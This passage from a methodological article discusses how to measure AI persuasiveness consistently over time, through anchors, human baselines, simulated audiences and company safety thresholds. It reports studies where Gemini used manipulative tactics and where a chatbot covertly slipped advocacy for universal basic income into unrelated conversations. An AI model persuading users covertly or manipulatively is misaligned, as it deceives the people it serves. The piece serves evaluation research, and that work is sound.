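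An anchor also has to be available to other researchers without becoming too familiar. Google DeepMind released the materials needed to repeat its studies (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). Publication lets anyone show the cards again, but it also lets a developer train a model to outperform them. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuasive AI.

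The anchor for a conversation has to be an old model with the same weights, settings and instructions, because the next participant will reply differently and a transcript can't respond. Researchers can keep a model they have downloaded, but a company can retire one it hosts. An old model's information also goes out of date, so its arguments for a new tax will sound confused once parliament has passed it.

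### People as the comparison

A human comparison group avoids the problem of outdated facts. Hackenburg and colleagues had human persuaders log in at the same times as the AI systems, so both faced the same public and the same news.

Human persuaders are a poor baseline for comparisons over many years, because they can learn from AI or get help from it. Each new study would also have to recruit persuaders with the same experience, pay and preparation as before.

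Researchers can also restrict the AI to human speed and length, although this takes some care. Models didn't reliably follow instructions about how long their messages should be, so Hackenburg and colleagues reset the target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

The AI's new target for average message length is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the human debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 50 words and the AI averaged 56 over the first 40% of the sample, the new target would be (50 − 0.4 × 56) / 0.6, or 46 words.

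This restriction on length helps show why an AI system is persuasive, and keeping it the same each year would remove any gains that come only from longer messages. An estimate of present influence should leave it out, because a real campaign wouldn't limit how much its chatbot writes.

### What participants know about AI

Hiding whether the persuader is a human or an AI keeps that label from affecting the score. Hackenburg and colleagues also avoided asking participants whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. They did ask how human the partner seemed, and later studies could repeat that question to track how much participants suspect they are talking to an AI.

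Researchers who want to measure AI's current influence should tell participants whatever people would know in the real setting they are concerned about. Users of ordinary chatbots know that they are talking to a machine, so hiding this from participants is unrealistic, though it suits a study of covert accounts on a discussion forum. Concealment also works badly when a reply of nearly 300 words arrives in under a second.

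If researchers record each participant's experience with AI, they can correct for changes in the makeup of their samples. Suppose a model moves heavy chatbot users by 5 points and everyone else by 11. If heavy users go from 30% to 70% of the sample, the average falls from 9.2 points to 6.8. Weighting the second sample so that heavy users count for 30% brings the average back to 9.2. But a heavy user in 2030 may have little in common with one in 2023, and people who have still barely used a chatbot by then will be unusual in other ways.

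It is better to ask people about their knowledge of AI and trust in it before the test. Akbulut and colleagues asked after the conversation, so the conversation could have affected the answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* measured trust in the chatbot beforehand. The estimated effect was larger among people who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

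Repeated sessions can show how people change with practice. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' three policy experiments had about four conversations each on average, and AI already had a lead in their first session. But a few sessions can't reproduce years of living with chatbots, and people who return to a study many times get practice at being studied. To measure what taking part teaches people, researchers could randomly assign them to enter early or late, then compare how returning participants and new recruits respond to the same anchor.

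### From a test score to present influence

For a particular decision, such as a vote, the earlier formula for a chatbot's average effect needs a third factor, the share of the effect that lasts until then:

influence = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect remaining

If a chatbot moves people by 13 points, reaches 2% of voters and keeps 40% of its effect until election day, it moves the average voter by about 0.1 points.

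The paper on the eight-week trial recommends that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. This is difficult to do with a representative sample of the public. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Of the people in the trial, 51% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72%.

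The size of the immediate effect can also depend on where the participants come from. Before the trial, the researchers tested a single conversation about universal basic income (UBI) on 1,000 people from Prolific. The conversation shifted their views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. In the trial, one open conversation shifted registered voters' views by 0.36 standard deviations. People on Prolific may be easier to persuade, but the voters had also spent weeks answering survey questions about UBI, which could have made their opinions firmer.

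A delayed follow-up survey measures how much of the effect remains, as long as enough people return. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, about 69% of participants answered the follow-up. The rate was similar whether they had talked with an AI or a person, which makes the comparison fairer, but those who returned may still differ from those who didn't. The delay should be the same every year if the goal is to track ability, but should match the time between the conversation and the decision if the goal is to estimate danger.

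An opposing persuader makes the test more like a real campaign. To track ability, researchers should keep one older model as the opponent from year to year, until it becomes too weak to be useful. To judge present danger, they should use the best system a rival could get. Testing every combination is expensive, because five systems make ten pairs, and each pair needs four versions of the debate to vary who argues which side and who speaks first, for a total of 40 per issue.

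All of these tests need real human participants. The eight-week trial sent single-use codes to email addresses in official voter records. This makes it hard for one person to open many accounts, but it doesn't stop voters from using AI agents. Tightening the checks can change the score by removing fake respondents, so researchers should run the old and new checks side by side for one round.

### Simulated audiences

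A simulated audience, in which a language model plays the participant, is the only kind that can stay exactly the same, because researchers can store the model and its instructions and reuse them ten years later. They still have to establish how closely the model's responses match people's.

Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, whether or not it had instructions to manipulate. They think this is probably because simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation. A simulated audience can therefore distort a test by changing what the persuader does, even before opinion change is measured.

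Counting tactics is also a poor substitute for measuring persuasion. In conversations with people about public policy, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when instructed only to argue for a side. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though this doesn't show that they caused it.

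Replaying real messages can also misrepresent exposure. Before the eight-week trial, the researchers took opening messages from participants' earlier conversations and checked how often the chatbot would mention UBI in response. In the final check, on 100 messages, it did so 30% of the time when instructed to argue for UBI and 23% when instructed to argue against it. In the trial, it mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. The earlier conversations included paid tasks such as researching economic data, which may have given it more opportunities to bring up UBI. The replay also understated the difference between the two instructions. In the trial, participants whose chatbot argued for UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for the others.

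The same researchers used a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, to compare hidden and open persuasion. For 437 real replies in which the chatbot had slipped in a mention of UBI, they generated another reply to the same message under an instruction to persuade openly. The reward model scored the hidden version higher in 67% of pairs. This is an easy way to estimate which approach would annoy users more, but it doesn't show how many would leave.

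None of these comparisons tests whether a simulated participant's opinion moves as far as a real person's. Researchers could check by giving the same anchor to real and simulated participants every year. If both groups moved by 6 points at first, and real people now move by 4 while simulated ones still move by 6, the 2-point gap estimates how much the public has changed. The estimate is reliable only for messages like the anchor. A company that trains its models against the simulation may also find arguments that persuade simulated participants but not real people.

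### Which audience the official thresholds assume

Some AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra precautions. The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded each from low to critical. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three categories and leaves persuasion out.

When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics drew attention to the removal. A ban on political campaigning requires no assumption about the audience, because a campaign breaks it even if it persuades nobody. But version 2 sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add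 safeguards or withhold a model.

Google DeepMind does set such a level in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. The level describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in ways that could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

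The definition refers to two different publics. The beliefs that change are those of people who use AI now, but according to a footnote, "additional" harm means harm compared with a baseline without generative AI. Researchers can no longer sample people from that world. The flip-card group is only a partial substitute, since its members also live among chatbots. The framework also cites "social defenses" against large-scale misuse as a reason not to require more costly security, so it assumes that the public can protect itself to some extent.

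Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with an AI model and 189 read cards. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro were more persuasive than the cards on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models and concluded that neither came near its alert threshold.

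Comparing a new model with an older one is good practice, but this study could have missed a moderate improvement. If the 421 people were split evenly between the models, the margin of error for the difference on a yes-or-no outcome would be up to about 10 percentage points. The result may also not apply elsewhere, since 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US in the larger set of studies showed significant differences.

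Under the framework, the main reason to test again is a change in the model, such as a new ability. If people came to trust chatbots more, an unchanged model could cross the threshold without triggering a new test. Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release, which might reveal the change. Regularly testing old models on new participants would detect it more directly.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

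The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced models. The code's chairs describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and reduce it until it is acceptable.

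Likelihood and severity depend on the people who will use the model, so the code calls for a current European audience. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) objects that the code's wording on manipulation is abstract, and wants it to name specific threats to elections, such as vote suppression. Naming them would also make it clearer whom to test, because a test of vote suppression needs eligible voters shortly before an election, and a general online panel would be a poor substitute.

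The AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques depends on how people respond to them. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it applies only where the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The same technique could therefore fall under the ban one year and outside it in another, if people had learned to resist it. This makes sense for a law about harm, but it means that a company's compliance doesn't show how capable its models are.

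### A bestseller milestone that keeps its meaning

The milestone "AI writes a *New York Times* bestseller" can be rewritten to name its readers, its rivals and its year. One version for 2027 would be: "An AI system can write novels that American readers in 2027 buy as often as that year's bestsellers, without knowing who wrote them." The organisers would publish these rules before the trial:

- **AI novels:** The system writes 20 novels from one-paragraph requests. Nobody edits them, and all 20 enter the trial.
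- **Rival novels:** Publishers supply 60 novels that they plan to release later in 2027. The ones that go on to reach the *New York Times* list set the standard. If fewer than ten do, the trial has no result.
- **Readers:** The organisers recruit 4,000 American adults, verify their identities, and include only people who bought at least two novels in the previous year.
- **Choice:** Each reader sees ten of the 80 books, with plain covers, a short description and the first chapter, but no author names, reviews or sales figures. Readers receive $20 to spend on books or keep, and can return a book within 30 days. Only copies that they keep count as sales.
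- **Pass mark:** At least ten of the 20 AI novels must sell as well as the median rival that reached the list.
- **Record:** The organisers archive the books and every purchase, and the verdict always carries the year 2027.

Requiring ten successes reduces the role of luck. About 500 readers would see each book, and if 10% of them bought it, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. If each of the system's novels independently had a 20% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 99% of trials, but ten or more would pass in only about 0.3%.

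Judges in 2028 and 2040 would apply the same rules to the same record, so they would reach the same verdict whether readers in 2040 loved machine-written novels or refused to read them. The quiet family saga from the earlier example, which sells well when nobody knows a machine wrote it, would have a good chance of passing. The clumsy thriller that sells only as "the first novel by a machine" would probably fail.

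This agreement requires a narrower claim, because the trial leaves out fame, advertising and recommendations from friends, which all help to make real bestsellers. A system could pass without any of its books reaching the bestseller list, and a publisher deciding whether to buy an AI novel would still need to know how readers react to the author's name.

A system released in 2035 would need its own trial, with that year's readers and competing novels. The organisers could include a few of the 2027 novels for comparison, choosing ones that most readers wouldn't recognise. If those sold worse than before, it would mean that readers or the competition had changed, but the 2027 result would still be valid.
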